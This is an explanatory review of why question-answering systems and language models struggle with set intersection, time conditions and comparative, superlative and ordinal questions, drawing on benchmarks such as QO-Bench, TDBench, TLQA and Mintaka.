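Qwen3.6-27B wrote the answers in every system except the last, where it extracted the events. The table gives recall in percent, allowing dates to be off by up to seven days.

| Operator | Questions | Supplied passages | RAG | Repeated search | GraphRAG local | GraphRAG global | Extraction to SQL |
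|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 150 | 77.6 | 53.6 | 55.4 | 3.5 | 7.3 | 50.6 |
| Filtering by role | 50 | 35.3 | 18.2 | 51.1 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 55.6 |
| Linking events by time | 239 | 52.3 | 11.1 | 15.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 21.1 |
| Ordering | 100 | 59.9 | 29.8 | 27.8 | 0.5 | 5.8 | 17.8 |
| Intersection | 91 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 50.9 |
| Counting and grouping | 155 | 56.2 | 30.0 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 51.2 |
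| All | 785 | 52.2 | 25.2 | 23.9 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 37.9 |

RAG has trouble with intersection questions mainly because retrieval misses necessary articles. The top 30 passages covered 55.6% of the articles needed for filtering questions but only 10.8% of those needed for intersection questions. Increasing the number of passages to 200 raised coverage for intersection questions to only 24.9%.

GraphRAG lost the exact values that the questions depend on. Its extraction step recorded 94.8% of the event dates, but only 30.9% appeared in the group summaries. A system can't select the takeovers of 2012 if the summary omits the year.

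When a system answers questions by extracting events into a SQL database, the events it misses have a compounding effect. At best, the model extracted 75.8% of the events. If a firm needs two events to qualify, and the misses are independent, the system should find 0.758², or about 57%, of the firms. On questions about firms that were buyers in two different years, it found 53.6%. The close match may be partly coincidence, because the system also lost answers by recording stock symbols in the wrong form, such as "AAPL.O" for "AAPL".

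The database couldn't answer questions that needed a field extraction had left empty. Extraction to SQL scored zero on questions that link a takeover's announcement to its completion. The identifier that links them appeared in 93% of the announcement records but only about 4% of the completion records.

### Is the 3.9% a limit of language models?

The researchers attribute the low intersection score to "an architectural mismatch, not a capacity limitation". They argue that a model that writes its answer as text is unsuited to combining sets, and that a better model of the same kind won't help. They point out that the same model lists single sets of events well, and that more capable models also failed when given the same passages.

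| Answer model | Filtering | Filtering by role | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning | 77.6 | 35.3 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash, without reasoning | 78.2 | 35.2 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek v4-pro, with long reasoning | 77.3 | 35.4 | 3.8 |

Earlier work cited in *ARIES* (2025), a paper on breaking problems into smaller ones, gives this view some support. In that work, models that had to answer directly had extreme difficulty intersecting two given sets. But two of the three models in QO-Bench could reason at length before answering, so the finding may not apply to them.

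The three models may also agree simply because the supplied passages lacked a necessary fact or the scoring rejected correct answers. Either flaw would make every model fail on the same questions. It is odd that a model without reasoning and one that used about 24,000 tokens of reasoning per question scored within a point of each other on all three operators in the table.

A general inability to combine conditions would not easily explain other results from QO-Bench. With supplied passages, Qwen scored 41.7% on questions about a change of chief executive and a takeover announcement at the same firm within 30 days of each other. It scored 7.8% when both events only had to fall in the same period, such as 2023. The first type seems harder because the model has to compare the dates as well as match the firms. Similarly, Qwen scored 43.6% on finding firms that were buyers at least a certain number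 of times, but zero on finding firms that were buyers in both of two years, though both tasks require collecting several events for the same firm. Differences in scoring might explain part of this, because some questions ask for pairs of events and others for firms.

On the question about firms with both events in the same period, the model scored 23.6% with repeated search, three times its score with the supplied passages. Searching should not have helped if those passages contained everything needed.

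On 83 of the 91 intersection questions, Qwen returned no firms at all. Listing every firm in the supplied passages should have given a high score, as long as the passages identified the firms, because recall doesn't penalise wrong answers and the passages were chosen to support the correct ones. An empty answer is therefore more likely to mean that the model found no proof of both conditions than that it mixed up two long lists. For example, a passage might describe a takeover without giving its year, or the prompt might have contained passages for only one of the two events. The model could also have been too cautious.

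People could settle much of this by trying to answer the 91 questions from the same passages. Another test would be to have the model use those passages to list the buyers of 2012 and the buyers of 2022 separately, then have a program intersect the lists. If that worked, the problem would be in how the model combines the sets. *Holistic Reasoning with Long-Context LMs* (2024) describes a benchmark that turns database rows into text, which controls exactly which facts the model receives and makes missing evidence easier to rule out.

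The comparison with SQL doesn't isolate the architecture either. The researchers gave that system a query skeleton for each of the 18 templates, so no language model had to interpret the questions. The parsers of 2018 made many of their errors in translating questions into queries. The 50.9% shows only that a database can intersect sets well when it has the records and a correct query. A fairer comparison would have a model write the query from the question.

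Scoring only recall also favours a system that returns long lists. Extraction to SQL returned more than twice as many answers as the gold set on 41.9% of the questions with list answers, compared with 1.2% for the model with supplied passages. Some of the extra answers were correct, because the 614 events are only a sample of what the articles report. For one question about 2013, the SQL system named Trimble, which met both conditions but was missing from the gold answer. The SQL system's precision is therefore uncertain, but its lead in recall on intersections is too large to come from long lists alone.

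No model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was given the questions, so the claim that a stronger model wouldn't help is untested on the leading models of 2026. Running those models on the same passages would test the claim only if someone first checked that the passages contain the answers.

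## Why do systems get the time in a question wrong?

A time condition narrows the answer just as a second actor does, but it is often harder to check. The question may name an event instead of a date, and a source may state a fact without saying when it was true. To answer "Who was US president during the Vietnam War?", a system has to do four things:

1. Notice that the question restricts the time.
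2. Turn "during the Vietnam War" into an interval with a start date and an end date.
3. Find the dates of each president's term.
4. Compare each term with the war.

A system that fails at the first step returns every president, just as QUINT and AQQU returned every Oscar winner when asked about 1986. Mistakes at later steps are harder to spot because they still produce a short, plausible list.

### The presidents of the Vietnam War

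Abujabal and colleagues date the war from 1 November 1955 to 30 April 1975. Two intervals overlap if each one starts no later than the other ends. For a term from s₁ to e₁ and a war from s₂ to e₂, the test is:

s₁ ≤ e₂ and s₂ ≤ e₁

| President | Term | Started by 30 April 1975? | Ended on or after 1 November 1955? | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truman | 12 April 1945 – 20 January 1953 | yes | no | no |
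| Eisenhower | 20 January 1953 – 20 January 1961 | yes | yes | yes |
| Kennedy | 20 January 1961 – 22 November 1963 | yes | yes | yes |
| Johnson | 22 November 1963 – 20 January 1969 | yes | yes | yes |
| Nixon | 20 January 1969 – 9 August 1974 | yes | yes | yes |
| Ford | 9 August 1974 – 20 January 1977 | yes | yes | yes |
| Carter | 20 January 1977 – 20 January 1981 | no | yes | no |

The answer is five presidents. A simpler test, such as whether the president took office during the war, would miss Eisenhower.

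A program can do this comparison without error, but historians don't agree on when the Vietnam War began. One possible start date is 1 November 1955, when the United States set up a military advisory group for South Vietnam. In its rules on veterans' benefits, the US Code of Federal Regulations (2011) starts the "Vietnam era" on 28 February 1961 for veterans who served in Vietnam and on 5 August 1964 for other veterans.

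| Start of the war | Presidents |
|---|---|
| 1 November 1955 | Eisenhower, Kennedy, Johnson, Nixon, Ford |
| 28 February 1961 | Kennedy, Johnson, Nixon, Ford |
| 5 August 1964 | Johnson, Nixon, Ford |

The rules also end the era a week later, on 7 May 1975, but this doesn't change the answer because Ford was president on both dates. By 2023, the start date for veterans who served in Vietnam had moved to 1 November 1955, according to the State of Tennessee's *Eligible Wartime Periods* (2023). The official definition therefore excluded Eisenhower in 2011 but included him by 2023.

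If the gold answer lists all five presidents and a system uses the 1964 date, the system returns only three of them, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 3/5. Dropping a constraint has the opposite effect, lowering precision while recall stays high. It is also debatable whether the system made a mistake.

Rounding dates can change the answer too. Eisenhower left office 39 days before 28 February 1961, so the exact dates exclude him. If the knowledge base stored only the year 1961 for both events, the test would include him.

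### From signal words to dates

*TEQUILA* (Jia, Abujabal and colleagues, 2019) describes an add-on that handles each of the four steps with hand-written rules. It treats a question as temporal if it contains a date, a known event, an ordinal, a signal word such as "before" or an opening such as "when". These clues can be misleading or absent. "After whom did Neymar's sister choose her last name?" contains "after" but has no time condition. "Under which coaches did Neymar play in Barcelona?" contains none of the clues, yet the answer should include only coaches whose time at the club overlapped with his.

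Small differences in wording also matter. "Which teams did Neymar play for before joining PSG?" asks for all his earlier teams, while the same question with "Which team" probably asks only for the last one.

TEQUILA splits a question in two at a signal word such as "before". If the second part is incomplete, TEQUILA adds words from the first. For example, it turns the second part of "who was the Brazil team captain before Neymar?" into a question about when Neymar was the captain. The split failed on "where did the pilgrims come from before landing in america?" because the software classified "landing" as a noun and applied the wrong rule.

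Next, TEQUILA needs dates for each candidate. Freebase attaches the date of a marriage directly to the marriage, but it can store a footballer's clubs separately from the dates when he joined and left them. It also has other dates for him, such as when he won awards. TEQUILA chooses the date field whose name is most similar in meaning to the relation in the question, and a wrong choice makes the final comparison meaningless.

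TempQuestions, a 2018 benchmark, has 1,271 temporal questions with answers from Freebase. It sorts them into four classes: explicit conditions, implicit conditions, ordinals and questions that ask for a time. ComQA counts ordinals as comparison questions. The table shows F1 scores out of 100.

| Class | AQQU | AQQU with TEQUILA | QUINT | QUINT with TEQUILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 31.1 | 44.6 | 32.6 | 42.2 |
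| Implicit | 14.5 | 29.3 | 27.0 | 15.7 |
| Ordinal | 32.7 | 38.6 | 26.1 | 37.7 |
| Asks for a time | 27.4 | 27.7 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| All | 27.2 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 34.0 |

TEQUILA raised AQQU's overall precision from 24.6 to 36.0 but lowered its recall from 48.0 to 42.3, so the time filter removed some correct answers along with the wrong ones. Its gains were most reliable on explicit conditions, where the question already contains the date. On implicit conditions, TEQUILA doubled AQQU's score but nearly halved QUINT's, perhaps because QUINT handled the rewritten questions poorly.

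In 2021, Jia and colleagues released a larger benchmark, TimeQuestions, which they compiled from several existing datasets. It has the same four classes, but a question can belong to more than one. For example, a question about Julie Andrews's first film after she and Tony Walton divorced is both ordinal and implicit. According to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Temporal Question* page, TimeQuestions has 16,181 questions and supersedes TempQuestions.

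Jia, Christmann and Weikum point out in *Tiq* that implicit conditions remained rare in such benchmarks. Their own benchmark, TIQ, contains only questions with implicit conditions. It provides the correct dates for each condition, so researchers can test the second step separately. *Faithful Temporal Question Answering over Heterogeneous Sources* (2024) reports such a test for the system FAITH, which first generates and answers a question about when the event in the original question happened.

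FAITH was much better at recognising that a phrase like "during the Vietnam War" needs dates than at finding the right ones. On TimeQuestions, it told these implicit questions from other temporal questions 98.9% of the time. On TIQ, the dates it found for the implicit conditions had a precision of only 0.537 and a recall of 0.562. The 98.9% makes recognising implicit questions look easier than it is, because every question in TimeQuestions is temporal and FAITH didn't have to pick them out from ordinary questions.

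FAITH normally keeps only its top prediction for the date of an event. Keeping several predictions raised recall but also included evidence from the wrong periods.

### Thirteen ways to compare two periods

"During" is one of 13 relations between time intervals that the computer scientist James Allen defined in 1983. Exactly one of them holds between any two intervals. TDBench, the benchmark in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering*, uses all 13. In the table, a is the interval of a fact, such as a president's term, and b is the period in the question.

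| Relation | Meaning | With a and b swapped |
|---|---|---|
| before | a ends before b starts | after |
| meet | a ends exactly when b starts | met-by |
| overlap | a starts before b and ends during b | overlapped-by |
| start | a and b start together, but a ends first | started-by |
| finish | a and b end together, but a starts later | finished-by |
| during | a starts after b and ends before b | contain |
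| equal | a and b start and end together | equal |

Allen's "overlaps" is narrower than the overlap test above, which is met by every relation in the table except "before" and "after". Eisenhower's term overlaps the war in Allen's sense, but Kennedy's falls during it and Ford's is overlapped by it.

A program takes a row from a database, picks a random time period and writes a query for one of the relations. GPT-4o turns the query into a question, and the database supplies the gold answer. The researchers checked 130 questions by hand and found that 91.5% matched their queries.

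One study compared the 13 relations between time intervals using prompts that contained the relevant rows, such as all US presidents with their dates, mixed with irrelevant ones. The models therefore didn't need to remember any dates, and mainly had to interpret the condition and compare intervals. A response counted as correct only if both the answer and the dates given as reasons were correct.

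The eight models did best on "equal" questions and worst on "contain" and "overlap" questions. They also handled conditions on the start of a term better than conditions on its end. The researchers suggest that "equal" is easy because such phrases are common in training data, but the format may matter more. An "equal" question gives the months when a term started and ended, so a model only has to find the row with those two dates. A "contain" question gives two dates that may not appear in any row, so the model has to work out whether the dates in each row are earlier or later than those in the question.

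Some failures on "contain" may be errors in the benchmark. In the paper's example, the question is which emperor of Japan began his reign before 1 October 2019 and ended it after 26 August 2024. The gold answer is Akihito, but according to the same example, his reign ended on 1 May 2019.

Some TDBench questions have no answer, such as which US president's term ended exactly half a year before 20 January 2001. No term ended in July 2000, but a model answered Bill Clinton, whose term ended on 20 January 2001. It had probably matched the date in the question and ignored "half a year before". The table shows how often each model answered correctly when the prompt contained the relevant rows.

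| Model | One correct answer | No correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2-72B | 63.4% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4 | 61.7% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.1% | 44.2% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 46.9% | 25.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 61.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 43.3% | 17.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 49.9% | 7.8% |

Most of the models gave names even when nothing fitted the question, although they were instructed to write "No answer" in that case. Llama and Gemma would look much better than GPT-3.5 in a test without such questions, but Gemma was barely better than GPT-3.5 at recognising an impossible condition.

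All eight models date from 2024 or earlier and were told to be concise. Longer reasoning helps a lot in comparing dates, as it did when Yu and colleagues had Qwen3 put events in order. These scores are therefore poor evidence of how well 2026 reasoning models compare intervals.

### Knowing when each fact was true

In TDBench's comparison test, each fact came with a start and end date. *Evaluating List Construction and Temporal Understanding capabilities of Large Language Models* (Dumitru et al., 2025) tested whether models could supply such dates themselves. Its benchmark, TLQA, has 1,655 questions that ask for all the teams an athlete has played for or offices a politician has held, with the years for each. The reference answers come from infoboxes, the summary tables in Wikipedia articles, and average 8.6 entries.

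Two measures compare the years that a model gives for an entry with the correct years:

- Temporal overlap = years in both / correct years
- Temporal Jaccard = years in both / years in either

Suppose a player was at a club from 2007 to 2010 and the model's answer is 2007 to 2012. The answer covers all four correct years, so the temporal overlap is 1. But it includes six years in total, so the temporal Jaccard is 4/6, or 0.67. An interval that is too long lowers only the temporal Jaccard, while one that is too short lowers both measures.

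The table gives GPT-4o-mini's scores out of 100. The F1 scores are for the list of teams or offices, and the scores in the other two columns are for the years of the entries the model got right.

| Source of the answer | F1 of the list | Temporal overlap | Temporal Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52.5 | 61.0 | 55.0 |
| Three retrieved infoboxes | 68.5 | 75.1 | 72.9 |
| The correct infobox | 93.4 | 96.0 | 94.9 |

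Even when the model named the right team or office, it often gave the wrong years. It made few mistakes when the prompt included the correct infobox, so most of its errors came from not having the dates. But an infobox makes the task unusually easy because it lists the years next to each entry. A newspaper article about a transfer may give only the day the player arrived.

Dumitru and colleagues also made 423 questions with a time span, such as "Which teams did David Beckham play for between 2000 and 2010?" On these, GPT-4o-mini's temporal overlap with the correct infobox was 96.3, but its temporal Jaccard was 84.6. They conclude that models still have trouble with where an interval starts and ends.

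Their Beckham example suggests another explanation. The model correctly gave 2007–2012 for his time at LA Galaxy, but the gold answer is 2007–2010 because the benchmark cuts each interval off at the end of the period in the question. The question asks only which teams he played for, so a model has no reason to shorten the dates, and doing so would make them wrong. The model's one clear mistake was leaving out Manchester United, where Beckham played until 2003.

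Models had more trouble answering from memory when a question defined the time by another event. When asked which positions the Canadian politician Rob Nicholson held after serving as minister of national defence, a model wrongly listed the defence post and left out his later role as shadow minister of justice. On 460 questions of this kind, GPT-4o-mini's precision was 44.9% from memory and 83.0% when it was given the correct infobox.

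### Evidence from the wrong period

Retrievers can return text about the wrong period because they mostly rank passages by topic, and reports on the same event in different years are similar in topic and vocabulary. One TDBench question is about who was president of the host country of the 7th Winter Olympics. Those Games took place in Italy in 1956, but the retriever returned a passage about the 1964 Games in Austria.

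Retrieval improved accuracy on questions about the leaders of Olympic host countries for four of the eight models and lowered it for the other four.

| Model | From memory | With retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 89.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 65.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4 | 67.2% | 35.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 77.8% | 40.9% |

In a separate test, the retriever found a document containing the answer for 67% of "after" questions but only 20% of "before" questions and 14% of "during" questions. It may have done better on "after" questions than on "before" questions because Wikipedia has more text about recent office-holders than about earlier ones.

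Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *TEMPO* using 1,730 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Most are long requests for explanations rather than factoid questions. A typical question might ask how something has changed since 2017, which requires evidence from before and after that year. The researchers tested 12 retrievers and had a language model judge whether the top ten documents fitted the periods in the question.

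| Retriever | Documents that fit the time | Required periods covered |
|---|---|---|
| DiVeR | 41.3% | 71.4% |
| ReasonIR | 38.2% | 72.4% |
| BM25 | 11.1% | 32.8% |

Even DiVeR and ReasonIR, which are designed for questions that require reasoning, found no suitable document for more than a quarter of the required periods. A system asked to compare two periods might therefore have documents for only one of them.

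Abdallah and colleagues also removed the time expressions from the questions. Ranking scores fell by only about 2 points out of 100 on average, and DiVeR's fell from 32.0 to 29.9. Retrievers seem to make little use of words such as "since 2017". Other words in the questions may still have indicated the period, though, as the name of a particular war or law does.

The retrieved documents then made the answers slightly worse. Llama 3 70B scored 77.3 out of 100 without any documents, 75.6 with those DiVeR retrieved and 73.8 with those BM25 retrieved. It scored 80.5 with the gold documents. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that evidence from the wrong time misled the model, which is plausible, but the documents could also have been irrelevant in other ways. To isolate the effect of time, researchers would have to swap a document for one on the same topic from another period, changing nothing else.

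A similar result from TLQA supports their suggestion. Adding just one irrelevant infobox to the correct one lowered the scores of Mistral 7B, another model in that study. Infoboxes that a retriever had ranked as similar to the question lowered scores more than random ones did.

### Who is the president?

"Who is the president?" doesn't state a time, so a system has to infer that it means now. If someone takes office after a language model's training data ends, the model can only get that information from the prompt or a search. Changes before that date can also be hard to recall, because the training data may contain years of text about the previous office-holder and only a few months' worth about the new one.

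In TDBench, models answering from memory about countries, athletes and organisations did best on facts from 2010 to 2015 and much worse on those from 2020 to 2025. In one TLQA example, a model listed only two of the six positions held by the Swedish politician Ulf Kristersson. It included his leadership of the Moderate Party but left out that he had become prime minister in 2022.

Systems also give outdated answers to questions outside politics. When asked who directed the most recent version of *Miracle in Cell No. 7*, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 both answered Lee Hwan-kyung, who directed the Korean original in 2013. The gold answer was the director of the 2019 Turkish remake.

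On TDBench's questions about current facts from Wikipedia, the eight models answered correctly 56.9% of the time on average. GPT-4o did best, with 73.9%. A model could also say "unsure" or name someone who had never held the post, so the other responses weren't all outdated.

35.2% of the responses had both the correct answer and the correct start date. About 38% of the correct answers came with a wrong start date. For example, one model correctly named the king of Sweden but gave the wrong date for the start of his reign.

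The start date matters because a model can give the correct name even when its knowledge is outdated. Donald Trump was president in 2020 and is president again in 2026. A model whose training data ended in 2020 would give the correct name today, but it would be referring to the term that ended in 2021. Asking when the current term began would expose the error.

TDBench tested date checking on DyKnow, an earlier benchmark that labels answers as correct, outdated or incorrect. Human checkers agreed with 69% of the "outdated" labels when the labels depended only on the answer, and with 95% when they also depended on the start date. The checkers counted an answer as up to date only if its date was also correct, which explains part of the increase.

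Gold answers also go out of date. TLQA includes a question about the offices that Joe Biden has held "to this day". Its gold answer lists him as president from 2021 to 2024 because the data comes from an April 2024 copy of Wikipedia. A model that gives the correct years, 2021 to 2025, would get a temporal Jaccard of 4/5 for that entry.

Search can provide newer information, but each page describes the world at the time someone wrote it. An article from November 2024 that calls Biden "the president" was correct when it appeared. To use it properly, a system needs today's date, the article's date and evidence of what has happened since. If the search finds nothing newer, the office-holder may not have changed, or the search may have missed articles about a successor.

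TDBench, TLQA and TEMPO can't show how often this still goes wrong, because none of them tested a model newer than 2024. A useful test would ask 2026 assistants, with and without search, about offices that changed hands shortly before and shortly after their training data ends. It would also have to record when each question was asked, since the correct answer could change from one day to the next.

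## Why are comparative, superlative and ordinal questions hard?

Web pages often name the highest mountain in the state of Washington, which is how one system in the ComQA test could answer that question. But as Abujabal and colleagues point out, web pages are unlikely to name the fourth highest. To find it, a system usually has to work out the ranking itself:

1. Choose the attribute to compare, which here is height.
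2. Choose the direction, from highest to lowest.
3. Collect all the mountains in Washington.
4. Find the height of each one.
5. Sort them.
6. Decide how to count ties.
7. Take the fourth.

| Peak | Height |
|---|---|
| Mount Rainier | 4,392 m |
| Mount Adams | 3,743 m |
| Little Tahoma | 3,395 m |
| Mount Baker | 3,286 m |
| Glacier Peak | 3,213 m |

Even with the right heights, the answer to "What is the fourth highest mountain in Washington State?" depends on what counts as a mountain. It is Mount Baker if Little Tahoma, a rocky peak on the side of Mount Rainier, counts, and Glacier Peak if it doesn't. Mount Rainier is the highest either way.

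Different steps cause trouble depending on where the system gets its facts.

| Step | Knowledge base | Text | A model's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute and direction | Several fields may fit a word like "largest" | A writer may have ranked by a different attribute than the user meant | The model may answer without comparing any attribute |
| Candidates | Some have no entry | They are spread over many pages | Obscure ones are harder to recall |
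| Values | Some are missing, outdated or in the wrong unit | Pages disagree or date from different years | The model may know a value and not use it |
| Sorting and position | Exact, if the query includes a sort | Easy only if a writer has already done the ranking | Unreliable without written reasoning |

Ties cause fewer problems, but a query can still handle them incorrectly. *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026), a study of how question wording affects language models, defines a superlative as expecting either a single extreme or a rule for breaking ties. Real questions often have neither. In 2025, *Ben-Hur*, *Titanic* and *The Return of the King* shared the record of 11 Oscars. A query that sorts films by Oscars and keeps the first row would return only one of the three correct answers. *West Side Story*, with 10, could also be ranked either second or fourth.

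### Largest by what?

The largest country is Russia by area and India by population. For "What is the largest city in the state of Washington?", Abujabal and colleagues name area as the attribute to sort by, though most people probably mean population. Seattle ranks first by both, so a system could choose the wrong attribute and still get the right answer.

The sort direction for a superlative depends on the attribute. The youngest person in a group has the lowest age but the latest date of birth, and knowledge bases usually store the date of birth.

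In *Semantic Interpretation of Superlative Expressions via Structured Knowledge Bases*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2015) built a program that made both choices, which Abujabal and colleagues later considered beyond the systems of 2018. Freebase had 1,795 relations with numbers or dates as values, such as the length of a river. To learn which superlatives go with which relations, the researchers searched Wikipedia for sentences with a superlative close to a matching Freebase fact. The article on the Nile, for example, has "the longest river in the world" in one sentence and 6,853 km in the next, which links "longest" to the length relation. They found 20,609 such sentences. Common words like "largest" were the most ambiguous, with about 30 possible relations each.

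A small neural network then learned to choose the relation from the words around the superlative. The program determined the sort direction by comparing the entity's value with those of other entities of the same type. Nearly all other rivers are shorter than the Nile, so "longest" must mean sorting from high to low.

On 135 questions, the program chose the right relation 48.9% of the time and the right direction 99.2% of the time. Choosing the direction was therefore much easier than Abujabal and colleagues suggested. Most of the relation errors came from missing training data. The 20,609 training sentences covered only 19% of the relations, but the program's precision on those relations was 92.9%. However, the researchers assumed that the type of thing being compared was already known. Without that information, such as whether "largest" refers to a city or a company, the program would have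 had many more relations to choose from.

Zhang and colleagues also added their program to an existing question-answering system, which then answered 14 of 35 superlative questions from Free917 and WebQuestions. Most of the other 21 either needed a relation missing from the training data or contained a phrase like "Best Actor Award", which has a superlative but doesn't require any sorting.

Sometimes the wording doesn't fully specify the candidates either. If Tom goes fishing with his friends and catches "the largest fish", the comparison is only with the fish the group caught that day. *Superlatives in Context* (Pyatkin, Webber and colleagues, 2024) collects 3,146 superlatives from encyclopedia articles, reviews, conversations, novels and news. About 42% have some part that the reader must infer. Given a single sentence, GPT-4 correctly identified what the superlative compared 77.9% of the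 time. On the cases that required inference, it was correct only 62.9% of the time, even with the whole paragraph.

Most of these superlatives were in statements. A factoid question asked on its own usually limits the candidates with a phrase such as "in the state of Washington". The problem is more likely in a follow-up question such as "And which one is the largest?"

### Missing mountains and wrong heights

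Ordinal questions are harder than superlative ones when the source is incomplete. Suppose a system's source includes each mountain with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and gives the right height for every mountain it includes.

| Question | Mountains it must know | Probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 1 | 0.9 = 90% |
| Second highest | 2 | 0.9² = 81% |
| Fourth highest | 4 | 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% |
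| Tenth highest | 10 | 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% |

If Mount Adams is missing from the list, every lower mountain moves up one place and the system gives the fifth highest as the fourth. A missing mountain ranked below fourth doesn't change the answer.

Missing data affects comparatives such as "Which rivers in Europe are longer than the Rhine?" less, because a missing river removes only one answer from the list. With the same 0.9 probability for each river, the system would return 90% of the correct rivers on average. But if there were ten, it would return the complete list only 35% of the time.

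In practice, the difference in difficulty between asking for the highest mountain and asking for the fourth highest is probably larger than in the table. The highest mountain tends to be famous, so a system is more likely to know it than the ones below it.

Wrong values can also put the wrong candidate first. A 1,500-metre peak is 4,921 feet high, and if a database lists it as 4,921 metres, it outranks Mount Rainier. If each of 100 candidates has an independent 1% chance of an error large enough to put it first, the chance of at least one false winner is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Adding more candidates makes the true winner less likely to be missing, but it also makes a false winner more likely.

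### Mintaka's scores by type

Mintaka lets researchers compare how the same systems perform on these question types. Sen and colleagues built it by having crowd workers write 20,000 questions about eight topics, including films, sports and history. The workers wrote 2,000 questions for each of eight complex types and 4,000 of any kind they chose. The complex types are comparatives, superlatives, ordinals, nested questions, intersections, counts, yes/no questions and questions with a negation, such as "Which Mario Kart game did Yoshi not appear in?"

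The best of the 2022 systems was a version of the language model T5 that Sen and colleagues had trained on Mintaka. Answering from memory, it got 38% of the English questions right. The table compares it with DPR, which reads retrieved Wikipedia passages, and Rigel, which follows relations in Wikidata.

| Type | T5 | DPR | Rigel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind of question | 41% | 31% | 19% |
| Nested | 21% | 14% | 9% |
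| Intersection | 44% | 37% | 30% |
| Comparative | 58% | 47% | 43% |
| Superlative | 42% | 29% | 13% |
| Ordinal | 30% | 27% | 9% |

Comparative questions in Mintaka compare two things, and the answer is usually one of the two or a yes or no. Guessing would score about 50%, so although comparatives look easiest, these results are weak evidence that any of the systems could compare values.

T5 did as well on superlatives as on questions not restricted to one type, most of which are simple. This makes sense if it had learned many of the superlative answers as single facts. It did worse on ordinals, which are less likely to appear in text with their answers. With about 400 test questions per type, T5's 12-point difference is too large to be chance, but DPR's 2-point difference could be.

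T5, DPR and Rigel all failed when asked for the second film of the Marvel Cinematic Universe "chronologically". T5 answered *Thor: The Dark World*, perhaps because it is the second Thor film. DPR answered *Iron Man*, having found no passage that named the second film. Rigel found all the Marvel films but could not sort them. The question is also ambiguous about which attribute to sort by. The second film is *The Incredible Hulk* by release date, but it is usually considered to be *Captain Marvel* by the order of events in the story.

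DPR could answer an ordinal question when the ranking was already in a passage. It correctly gave 2003 as the year of Roger Federer's first Grand Slam title because it found a sentence about "his first Grand Slam title in the 2003 Wimbledon Championships".

Comparatives remained a problem when researchers gave later language models facts from a knowledge base. *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2023) reports that facts chosen for their relevance helped with every type of Mintaka question it tested except comparatives, where even randomly chosen facts worked better. One of the questions was whether LeBron James or Steph Curry had won more season MVP awards. Answering it requires both players' totals, so relevant facts about only one of them are not enough.

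In *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs*, Salnikov, Le and colleagues (2026) had T5, Mistral and Mixtral models generate many possible answers to each Mintaka question. The models' first choice was often wrong even when the correct answer was among their top 10 to 40. They then reranked the answers using the shortest paths in Wikidata between each answer and the entities in the question, which helped weaker models most. This may help less with ordinal questions, because a path from Washington to Mount Baker shows that the mountain is in the state but not how many others are higher.

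### Comparing two remembered facts

A model answering from memory can fail to compare two values even when it can recall each one. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* with small models trained on biographies of 100,000 invented people until they could recall nearly everyone's date of birth and field of study. They also gave each of 100 fields an arbitrary "luckiness" score and trained the models on questions such as whether Anya's field was luckier than Sabrina's. They then tested the models on people who had not appeared in the training questions.

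Half of the training examples stated the relevant facts, such as "Communications; Music", before the answer. This let the researchers test the same model with and without written reasoning.

| Comparison | People in the training questions | Always giving the more common answer | Direct answer | Both facts written first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth month | 10,000 | 54.2% | 67.0% | 87.7% |
| Birth month | 50,000 | 54.2% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
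| Field of study | 10,000 | 50.5% | 54.1% | 88.8% |
| Field of study | 50,000 | 50.5% | 55.0% | 99.6% |

In the last row, the model scored 99.6% when it wrote down the two fields before answering, so it must have known them and learned which is luckier. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain why it did only slightly better than guessing when it had to answer directly. Training only on direct answers didn't help either, and the score was 53.9%. In a larger experiment, accuracy on fields stayed close to chance even after 2.5 million training examples.

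The models learned to compare months directly, but needed far more examples than the task seems to require. There are only 144 ordered pairs of months, compared with 10,000 pairs of fields.

Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar weakness in GPT-4. It gave celebrities' birth dates correctly 99% of the time, but when asked directly which of two people was born earlier, it was right only 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that GPT-4's training data included fewer examples about the older group. But birth dates within a single decade are also closer together, which could make them harder to compare.

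They conclude that the weakness may be inherent in language models and hard to overcome by making them larger. Other results suggest this is too pessimistic. The small transformer that Wang and colleagues trained for a very long time learned to compare facts without writing them down. Claude Opus 4.5 could usually add two recalled numbers without written reasoning, and comparing two numbers should be no harder than adding them.

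### Fame and word order

When a model doesn't compare the values, it still has to choose one of the two entities. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied what determines this choice in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*. They asked ten open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" The questions covered ten attributes, including mountain height and city population. Separately, they asked each model for the numerical values.

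Ranking entities by a model's own numerical estimates gave more correct answers than asking the model to compare the entities. For example, a model might give a greater length for the Nile than for the Danube and still answer that the Danube is longer.

The researchers identified three other influences on the answer: which entity the question mentions first, which is more popular, and which is more strongly associated with words like "longest". These often point to the same answer. Mount Everest is the highest mountain, the most famous, and the one most closely associated with "highest". To separate the influences, the researchers selected questions so that each influence pointed to the correct answer exactly half the time, in every combination with the others.

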